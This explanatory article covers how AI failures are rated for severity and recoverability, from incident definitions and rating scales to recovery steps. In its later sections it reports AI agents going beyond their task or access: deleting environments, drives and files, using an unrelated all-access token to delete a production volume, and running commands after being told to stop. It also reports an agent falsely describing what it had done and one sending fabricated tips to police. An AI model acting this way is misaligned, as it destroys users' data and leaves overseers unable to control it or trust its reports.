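# Classifying AI failures by severity and recoverability, and why a superintelligent system's failure is treated as a separate class

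## What counts as an AI failure and how failures are sorted

An AI failure is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does not do what its makers or users meant it to do. Failures range from a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acts on to a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. The two most important properties for ranking them are severity and recoverability. Severity is how many people a failure harms and how badly. Recoverability is how far people can stop a failure, reverse its effects and make up for the losses, and how much time and money that takes. Some researchers put the failures of a superintelligent system, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in a separate class because they expect that nobody would be able to try again after such a failure.

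The severity of an AI failure does not determine how recoverable it is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from public records involving AI agents, which are systems that run commands and carry out tasks for a user. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, but it deleted and recreated a software environment and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing the cache of a single project, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. The outage presumably affected far more people than the deletion did, but it ended within a day.

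### Failure, error, incident and near miss

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies to AI the engineering definition of failure from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety. A system or component fails when it does not, or cannot, perform its expected function for a specified time under specified environmental conditions. An error is a static condition that may lead to a failure. In a much-repeated story, developers trained a program to recognise tanks in photographs, and it learned to tell the backgrounds apart instead. The error was in the program from the end of training, but the program failed only when someone showed it a tank against a background it did not associate with tanks.

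Under this definition, a failure need not hurt anyone, and a system can do harm without failing. Scott and Yampolskiy do not strictly follow the definition when they list as a failure the Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media. They grant that the software has exactly its intended effect, but they include it because many western observers would consider that effect harmful.

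The word "incident" is better suited to such cases, since it starts from the harm. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, whether or not the system malfunctioned. For the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

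- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is in their terms a "hazard", and they file near misses there.

Some definitions of an AI incident include near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025) use such a definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and add that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, also includes what its editors call near harm. Legal definitions tend to be narrower because they trigger duties to report.

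Atherton and McGregor (2026), in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count an event as near harm if the system set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something independent of the system broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard worked. This rule is sensible for an archive of harm, but it mostly excludes the occasions on which safeguards worked, so nobody can use the archive to work out how often they do. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

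The database's editors also ask whether similar harm would probably have happened without the AI system, and they exclude ordinary annoyance. A chatbot's false answer that no one relies on is therefore a failure but usually not an incident. The entries are allegations from public sources, and the editors do not independently judge whether they are true.

### Yampolskiy's timeline and what a list can show

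*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) contains an early and much smaller collection, a timeline of 16 failures between 1959 and 2016. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and the second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke. The timeline starts with the General Problem Solver, a program that failed to solve real-world problems. Later entries include a false alarm from a nuclear early-warning system in 1983, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, a fatal self-driving car accident, and the one game that a champion-level Go program lost in 2016.

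Yampolskiy uses three rules to keep his list short. He counts only failures of the intelligence that designers meant a system to have, which excludes most accidents with ordinary software and industrial robots. He lists only the first occurrence of each failure, and he leaves out failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts. The first rule is hard to apply consistently. For example, the list includes a robot built to grab car parts that grabbed and killed a worker in 2015.

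He generalises from these cases: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He concedes that this may seem trivial, but uses it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that medical AI will misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not. These predictions are hard to refute because "eventually" sets no date or rate, so a system that has never failed may still fail later. The generalisation is sound as a design assumption, since it amounts to advice to plan for failure, but it doesn't help predict which systems will fail often or badly.

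Yampolskiy also predicts that the frequency and severity of failures will rise in proportion to the capability of AI systems. He reasons that a general AI would combine the abilities of all the narrow ones, so it could fail in all the ways they do, in further ways when several of those failures combine, and in entirely new ways. He also says that the timeline already shows an exponential trend.

Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, and only three from before 2010, but this is weak evidence of a trend. Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people asked in 2016 will mostly think of recent news. He keeps only first occurrences, so he is counting new kinds of failure, and that count depends on how finely one divides them. He has no count of the systems in use, so he can't calculate a failure rate. As for severity, the nuclear false alarm had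 by far the largest potential harm, and it is the third oldest entry.

A hand-picked list can establish that a kind of failure happens at all, because one well-documented case is enough. A long list can also show which mechanisms recur.

Larger collections leave little doubt that reported incidents are rising. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, also shows a rise, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. Both sources depend largely on press reports, however, and the AI Incident Database, which is edited by humans, leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. AI use also grew over the same years, so the figures don't show whether the rise comes from more failures per system, more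 systems in use, or more journalists looking for failures.

The collections are also far from complete. Wang and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the other main repository, AIAAIC, on a small sample of incidents with "agent" in the title. Only six of the 30 distinct incidents appeared in both. They warn that their counts, drawn from 695 incidents in the two repositories, cover documented incidents and don't measure how common any failure is.

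The first half of Yampolskiy's prediction has held up for total failures, but not yet for failures per use. The second half remains open because a raw count of incidents doesn't measure severity.

### Scott and Yampolskiy's four dimensions

Three years after the timeline, Scott and Yampolskiy proposed a way to classify the kind of failures it lists. They hoped that systematic labels would make it easier to choose a response to a failure and help developers focus their risk assessments. Each failure gets a string of short codes that describe it along four dimensions.

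| Dimension | Question | Levels and codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequences | What kind of effect, and on whom? | Individuals: physical (CIP), mental (CIM), emotional (CIE), financial (CIF). Corporations: financial (CCF), cultural (CCC). Communities: financial (CYF), social (CYS), cultural (CYC) |
| Agency | How far did people intend it? | Accidental (AA), negligent (AN), intentional (AI), malicious (AM) |
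| Preventability | How hard was it to prevent? | Trivially preventable (PT), with some difficulty (PS), with great difficulty (PD), unpreventable (PU) |
| Life-cycle stage | When did the fault enter the product? | Concept (LC), design (LD), development (LE), testing (LT), operation (LO), decommissioning (LG) |

"Mental" consequences are changes in belief, such as those fake news produces, while "emotional" ones include depressive states. A community can be anything from a family to a nation. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if nobody did foresee it but somebody could have, and intentional if someone caused it deliberately but without malice, perhaps expecting a milder effect. The life-cycle stage matters because, by an old rule of thumb in software engineering, an error costs ten times as much to fix at each stage as at the one before. A design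 error that surfaces only in operation would therefore cost a thousand times as much to fix as one the designers catch.

In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian whom its software had dismissed as a false positive, a detection of something not really there. Earlier, too many reactions to genuine false positives had made the ride jerky. Scott and Yampolskiy tag the death as CIP, AN, PS, LT. CIP stands for a physical consequence to an individual. AN means the failure was negligent, because Uber could have foreseen it but did not. PS means Uber could have prevented it with some difficulty, and LT means the fault originated in testing.

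Scott and Yampolskiy admit that two of these four judgements, agency and preventability, involve unavoidable subjectivity, and they give no measure of how often two coders would agree. They rate a fatal Tesla crash, in which the car had asked the driver to intervene, as accidental and preventable only with great difficulty, but another reader might well call it negligent. Wang and colleagues did measure agreement, though on an easier judgement than blame. Two of their researchers independently screened 50 candidate incidents for inclusion and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

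Even soft codes are useful for rough counts. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database for *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. That share is probably out of date, since two of the three incidents Stanford HAI highlights from 2025 are frauds. One used deepfake videos of an actor, and the other used cloned shopping websites.

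A more serious gap for ranking failures is that none of the scheme's four dimensions measures severity. The consequence codes give the type of effect and the type of victim, but not how severe the effect is or how many people it affects. A physical consequence can be anything from an inconvenience to a death, and "individuals" can mean one person or every human being. Scott and Yampolskiy gave the same tag (CIP, AN, PS, LT) to the pedestrian's death and to an accident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray. They treat severity only in a separate chart of future scenarios, which ranks five broad classes, from autonomous weapons to self-replicating machines, by severity and by the number of people affected. The chart is not to scale, and they describe its placements as qualitative assessments meant to provoke strategic planning.

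Scott and Yampolskiy's classification does not cover recoverability. Its preventability rating concerns what people could have done before a failure, not what they can do afterwards. They rate the flash crash of 2010 as "preventable with great difficulty", yet the Dow Jones index was down by about 9% for only 36 minutes. They rate another failure as easier to prevent. In that case, a company's automated workflow dismissed an employee by mistake and nobody could stop it. Correcting the mistake took three weeks, and by then the employee did not want to come back.

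### Sorting by cause and sorting by harm

Scott and Yampolskiy tried to classify both why an AI incident happened and what harm it did, but most later schemes do only one of these. Sidhu and colleagues use this division in their review of how institutions handle AI incidents. The schemes that classify causes include the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which records a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the incident, and marks each label as known or potential. They also include the causal taxonomy of MIT's AI Risk Repository, which derives from another of Yampolskiy's papers and sorts by entity, intentionality and timing. Among the schemes that classify harm, the one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.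 MIT's second taxonomy divides harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Sidhu and colleagues see no need to choose between the two groups. Competing definitions of "incident" cause friction because legal obligations depend on them, but a repository can use several taxonomies at once to answer different questions. That seems right, since an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause, while a regulator deciding what to deal with first needs to know the harm. Causal schemes also become outdated faster. One built around the technologies in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

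A severity rating fits naturally into a scheme that sorts failures by harm, but recoverability has no settled place in either group of schemes. CSET has proposed a reporting scheme that includes "remediability", but Sidhu and colleagues point out that a person filing a report may not yet know whether the damage is repairable. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two main public repositories has a field for whether the outcome is reversible.

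## Rating how severe a failure is

To rate the severity of an AI failure, a rater first establishes whom it harmed, how and how badly, how many people it affected, and how certain it is that the AI system caused the harm. The rater then compares these facts with written descriptions of a few severity levels and picks the closest one. The rating is a word such as "minor" or a number, usually from 1 to 5. Some schemes rate each type of harm separately.

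Establishing the facts is often the hardest part of rating severity. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable. For example, a reporter may know that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice but not whether anyone followed it.

### Scales for weapons, aircraft and nuclear plants

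Engineers in other fields have rated severity for decades. *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (US Air Force, 2023), the active edition of the US military's system safety standard, has four severity categories. Engineers use them to rate the possible results of a hazard before anything has gone wrong.

| Category | People | Environment | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
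| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

A hazard has to meet only one of the conditions in a row of the table, so the standard rates severity by the worst single consequence. The number of victims hardly matters, since a single death gets the same catastrophic rating as a thousand. The severity ratings also take some account of recoverability, because permanent disabilities and irreversible environmental damage rank above temporary disabilities and reversible damage.

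US and European aviation regulators classify aircraft system failures by their effect on the flight and set a maximum average rate for each class.

| Class | Effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
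| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from past accident rates. There was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. Severity in aviation includes the loss of safety margins as well as injuries, so a failure that leaves the pilots badly overloaded is rated hazardous even if everyone lands safely.

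The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains, rates events that have already happened. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters separately assess the effects on people and the environment, the effects on radiation barriers inside the plant, and how many safeguards were left. The event gets the highest of the three ratings, so one that released nothing and hurt nobody can still reach level 3 if almost no safeguards remained. A scale based only on actual harm would rate the theft of a powerful AI model as negligible until the thief used the model.

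INES also has a ceiling. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at level 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material.

### The CSET framework

The most widely used definition of AI harm comes from CSET, the Georgetown centre whose scheme separates tangible from intangible harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the definition four elements: (1) an entity experiences (2) a harm, or a reasonable chance of one, that (3) links directly to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. The link is direct only if the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash does not count as an AI harm. The death in the 2018 Uber crash does count, because it followed from how the car's software classified the pedestrian.

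Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harms because people agree more readily about tangible ones. CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently, and they disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the match. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

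The framework doesn't rate severity. Hoffmann and Frase leave that to future work, along with "spread", or how widely a harm extends. An earlier CSET scheme from 2021 included a severity scale, which human annotators applied to 100 incidents. The counts below come from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

| Level | Meaning, in brief | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
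| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on finances, property or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
| Critical | Many people killed, or serious national or global disruption | At most 1 |
| Unclear | | 16 |

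Nearly half of these incidents did negligible harm, and the annotators could not tell how much harm another sixth did. Each level above negligible covers harm that nearly happened as well as harm that did, so an incident can be rated "severe" without hurting anyone. The ratings are also inconsistent in at least one case. The annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents but rated at most seven as severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident has a lower rating or none.

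### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Most entries in the AI Incident Database have no human severity rating, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a large language model to rate every incident.

In the original version of the tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a Claude model first summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms by category. In a second request, the model rated each harm using only that structured list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tool rated ten categories of harm based on CSET's, from physical harm to privacy infringement, and the tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

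*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tracker covered 1,366 incidents in March 2026, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now gives 1,600. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the most detailed severity data, an export of June 10, 2026, with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three ratings in each of the ten original categories: a direct rating for harm that the incident itself caused, an indirect rating for secondary harm, and an inferred rating for further harm that the model deduces from the description. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in total.

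Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) are at level 1 and only ten are at level 5. Level 1 includes every incident with no reported harm of the type being rated.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that the initiative is part of, has published the thresholds of a closely related scale. Experts (over 270, according to slides published by NIST, the US standards agency) used it to judge how severe the harm from 24 AI risks might be between 2025 and 2030. Three of the scale's ten columns appear here.

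| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
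| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

The scale has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. Ten incidents are rated level 5 for direct financial harm, but ten separate losses of $100 billion would be hard to miss, so either the tracker uses lower thresholds or the model overrated some of these incidents.

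The tracker also provides some evidence about Yampolskiy's prediction that failures will become more severe as AI becomes more capable. In an older version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories had increased every year since 2012 and had almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But the total number of reported incidents was also rising, which may partly explain the increase. The evidence of a shift in severity is better for toxic and malicious content, where the number of negligible ratings fell each year over seven years.

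### How far raters agree

The only direct measurement of agreement on this scale comes from a small test. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in ten harm categories. Their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large differences more than small ones, was 0.31, conventionally labelled "fair". The same two reviewers reached 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels. The severity score may be low partly because most of the ratings are "negligible", which makes chance agreement high, so a few disagreements lower kappa a lot.

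The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings, which the initiative used to test eight language models. Several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is a reasonable case for using a model on 1,600 incidents that nobody has time to read, but the reviewers had not agreed closely to begin with. Mylius estimated from earlier spot checks that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. That is a large error, because a single point on the scale can be the difference between 99 deaths and a million.

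Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average when the initiative ran it repeatedly on the same incident. This consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### One death on two scales

The Uber crash, which killed one person, shows how much a rating depends on the scale. Under MIL-STD-882E, a death is "catastrophic", the highest of the four categories. On the MIT FutureTech scale, one death is "substantial", the third of five levels. On the 2021 CSET scale, it is "severe", one level below "critical", the highest.

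The two scales give the same case different ratings because they have different purposes. A military engineer uses the standard to decide which hazards need attention before a system enters service, including any that could kill someone. The MIT FutureTech scale has to cover outcomes as severe as human extinction.

Each scale obscures different distinctions between failures. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, as Hoffmann and Frase note, but MIL-STD-882E puts them in the same category as the pedestrian's death. The MIT tracker separates the cases better, rating physical harm as 4 for the 737 Max and 2 for the warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. But a disaster that killed 900,000 people would also get a 4.

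Both scales barely account for small permanent losses. When Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's drive partition, most of the data was permanently lost, yet the failure is negligible on either scale unless the files were worth a lot of money.

### Why severity levels do not add up

Severity ratings can't be combined to find out whether this year was worse than last year or which type of harm deserves the most effort, because the levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Suppose that in one year nine incidents are at level 1 for physical harm and one is at level 5, while in the next year all ten are at level 2. The averages are 1.4 and 2.0, so the second year looks worse, even though nobody died that year and the level 5 incident in the first year may have killed over a million people.

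A rater using a logarithmic scale such as INES can partly fix this by converting levels back into amounts of harm. If level *n* stands for 10ⁿ units of harm, the first year totals 100,090 units and the second 1,000, which restores the right order. This works only if every step multiplies the harm by about the same factor. The steps are uneven on the MIT FutureTech scale, where level 3 for physical harm covers about a hundredfold range (1 to 99 deaths) and level 4 covers a ten-thousandfold range.

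Different types of harm also lack a common unit. Mylius does not claim that the same level is equivalent across categories. MIT FutureTech nevertheless told its experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm, and the tracker includes a chart of each incident's highest rating in any category. Both practices assume that a 4 for privacy is about as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Under that assumption, a data breach affecting slightly more than a million people is worse than an accident that kills 99.

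Money is usually proposed as the common unit for comparing harms. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses. This is close to the $10 million that MIL-STD-882E places alongside a death, and it fits level 3 of the MIT FutureTech scale. The scale's death and financial columns no longer match at level 4, where a million deaths would be valued at about $13 trillion, 1,300 times the $10 billion at which the financial column stops.

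Even with an agreed unit, philosophers dispute whether many small harms can ever outweigh one large one. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. He argued that we must rescue the technician immediately, even if this interrupts a football match, however many people are watching. Alastair Norcross defends adding up small benefits and harms, pointing out that people accept some additional road deaths in exchange for being able to drive faster, and few of them think this is wrong. An AI product that wastes a minute of a hundred million people's time and kills one person raises the same question. Any severity scale implies an answer. MIL-STD-882E largely ignores the number of people affected, while the privacy column of the MIT FutureTech scale depends on it.

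The safest course is to keep the ratings separate and report the number of people affected beside them. But this doesn't rank the failures, and an organisation with a limited budget needs a ranking.

### Attempts to rank harms anyway

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) ranked types of harm using only the order of the severity levels. Their score, AIH, is the area under a curve that plots severity rank against the cumulative share of incidents. Political and physical harms ranked highest on annotated incidents from the AIAAIC repository, and they recommended urgent action on both. The ranking stayed stable when they added noise to the annotations.

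Giudici and colleagues calculated AIH for the MIT tracker's ratings, which run from 0 to 5 in the export. For six levels, the area works out as

AIH = (average rating + ½) / 6.

If every incident had a rating of 1, the score would be exactly 0.25, and the published score for direct environmental harm is 0.2499. So AIH is the average rating in another form. Averaging treats the levels as equally spaced, which is the assumption the method was meant to avoid. Vei and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they note that AIH is a linear transformation of an older index based on average ranks.

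Giudici and colleagues then used Lorenz zonoids to analyse the direct, indirect and inferred ratings together. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally something is distributed, such as income among households, and the Gini index summarises that inequality in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. For each type of harm, they counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5, separately for the three kinds of rating, and calculated how unequally the incidents were spread over the levels.

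| Type of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct rating (from AIH) | Relative distance-Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
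| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. The Gini index is high when incidents cluster at one level, whichever level it is. If all the incidents were at level 1 on all three kinds of rating, the index would be 4√3/15, or about 0.462, and it would be the same if they were all at level 5. Environmental harm ranks first, at 0.4612, because almost none of the recorded incidents did any noticeable environmental harm.

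Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not indicate greater absolute severity, but they still suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve a closer look when planners set priorities. The numbers don't support this suggestion. Counting the incidents at levels 4 and 5 in each category would be more useful for this purpose and much simpler.

The AIH rankings also differ between datasets. Physical harm ranks near the top in the AIAAIC data but seventh of ten in the MIT data. The two datasets have different incidents, categories and raters, so a ranking probably depends as much on the dataset as on how severe the harms are.

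### Harms that never become incidents

No formula can correct for harms that are missing from the data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates individual incidents, so, as the Initiative acknowledges, it does not capture harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. Newspapers do not report the electricity that data centres use every day as an incident, either. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker's June export are in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 567 that involve malicious actors. In an older version of the tracker, only one incident had a direct environmental rating above negligible.

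Press coverage also shapes the rest of the collection. In 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Deepfake scams are prominent among the database's new entries because they are prominent in the news, according to a roundup it published (AI Incident Database, 2026).

It is also unclear how to count a harm that one system does to many people. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, since the same events can be counted as one large incident or thousands of small ones, and some harms look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate. The Dutch tax authority relied on a risk prediction system when it wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, pushing many of them into debt. A rater looking at one family's case would have rated it as a financial loss at one of the lower levels. The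 scale of the harm became clear only in 2018, when investigative journalists connected the cases.

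## Rating whether a failure can be undone

To rate the severity of a failure, a rater has to establish what harm it did. To rate its recoverability, the rater also has to estimate what people can still do about that harm. Recovery has five steps, and any of them can fail even if the others would have worked:

1. noticing the failure
2. stopping the AI system
3. stopping harm that is already in motion
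4. restoring the earlier state
5. compensating for whatever nobody can restore

These steps were easy in one failure from November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back from lunch to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. The deletion had already finished, Claude had reported it, and Dropbox still had copies of the files.

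### A failure at each step

If a failure is noticed late, the means of recovering from it may already be gone. In *Please Stand By*, the operator of a small video site, writing as Libre Solutions Network, describes accidentally wiping the site's database during an upgrade that took several days. By the time the operator noticed, the regular backup had overwritten the old data. The result would have been the same if an AI agent had made the mistake. The false fraud accusations against Dutch families also weren't recognized as a failure until 2018.

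People can also misjudge a failure by trusting the system that caused it. In an interview with Fortune (2025), a user of Replit's coding agent said he should have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted his database, because the claim was wrong.

The next step is to stop the system, but an instruction to stop doesn't always work. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), cites a December 2025 case in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning. The user could presumably still have closed the program.

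Harm can continue after the system or person that started it is gone. In October 2026, intruders who used AI agents to search for weaknesses broke into Railway, a cloud company that hosts customers' software. Railway removed them the next day, Inc. Russia reports, but they had already obtained customers' passwords and access keys. Fraudsters used stolen credentials to run up about $740,000 in charges at AI services. Although this was an attack rather than an AI failure, an agent that accidentally published its user's keys would cause the same problem, because a leaked key works until somebody revokes it. Stopping the harm also disrupted customers. Railway suspended their deployments while it investigated, which effectively froze their websites and applications, according to UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*.

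Restoring the earlier state usually requires a copy that the failure did not reach. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a project. The old test copy contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent's clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, which took 103 seconds according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer was using Git, which stores past versions of files, but the script deleted those too. Git could still list thousands of filenames but not recover their contents. Using GitHub properly would have kept a copy elsewhere, but the developer admitted to not having done so. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since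 been deleted.

If nobody can restore the state that existed before an action, people may still be able to offset the harm it caused. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions "compensatable" and gives the example of following an erroneous notification with a cancellation message. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent fabricated information about an unsolved murder to a US police website while carrying out test tasks, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. Anthropic can tell the police that the tip is false, but it can't give back any time officers spent on it. No payment can compensate the woman who died in the 2018 Uber crash, so that harm can't be offset.

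### What persistence measures

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rate part of recoverability under the name "persistence". They define it as the difficulty of interrupting the "harm trajectory" of an event, which has two components:

- the difficulty of preventing the AI system from taking further unintended actions that cause harm
- the difficulty of interrupting the immediate harmful process that the system has started

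Persistence covers stopping the system and any harm under way, but not undoing the damage already done. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up.

A failure can have almost no persistence and still be permanent. Two minutes after Claude Code started deleting the developer's files, the deletion had finished and the files were gone. Conversely, if an AI system kept a website offline for weeks despite every effort to stop it, but left the data intact, the failure would be persistent but easy to reverse once it ended.

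Stix and colleagues use economic impact to measure both severity and persistence. They argue that harm which takes longer to interrupt generally costs more, and cite evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. This is reasonable for a blackout, but a deletion can do all its damage at once. They use the same dollar estimate for both properties in the 12 scenarios they compare, because the scenarios contain too little detail to estimate persistence separately. They acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent. Their chart, from which they derive three degrees of loss of control, therefore plots the same estimate on both axes.

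### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented dispute over whether an AI failure was recoverable concerns PocketOS, a small company that Crane founded. Car rental businesses use its software for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the failure to 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

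To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets software send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. He writes that Railway did not warn him of this and offered no tokens with narrower access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab responds for Railway that narrower tokens did exist, but he concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

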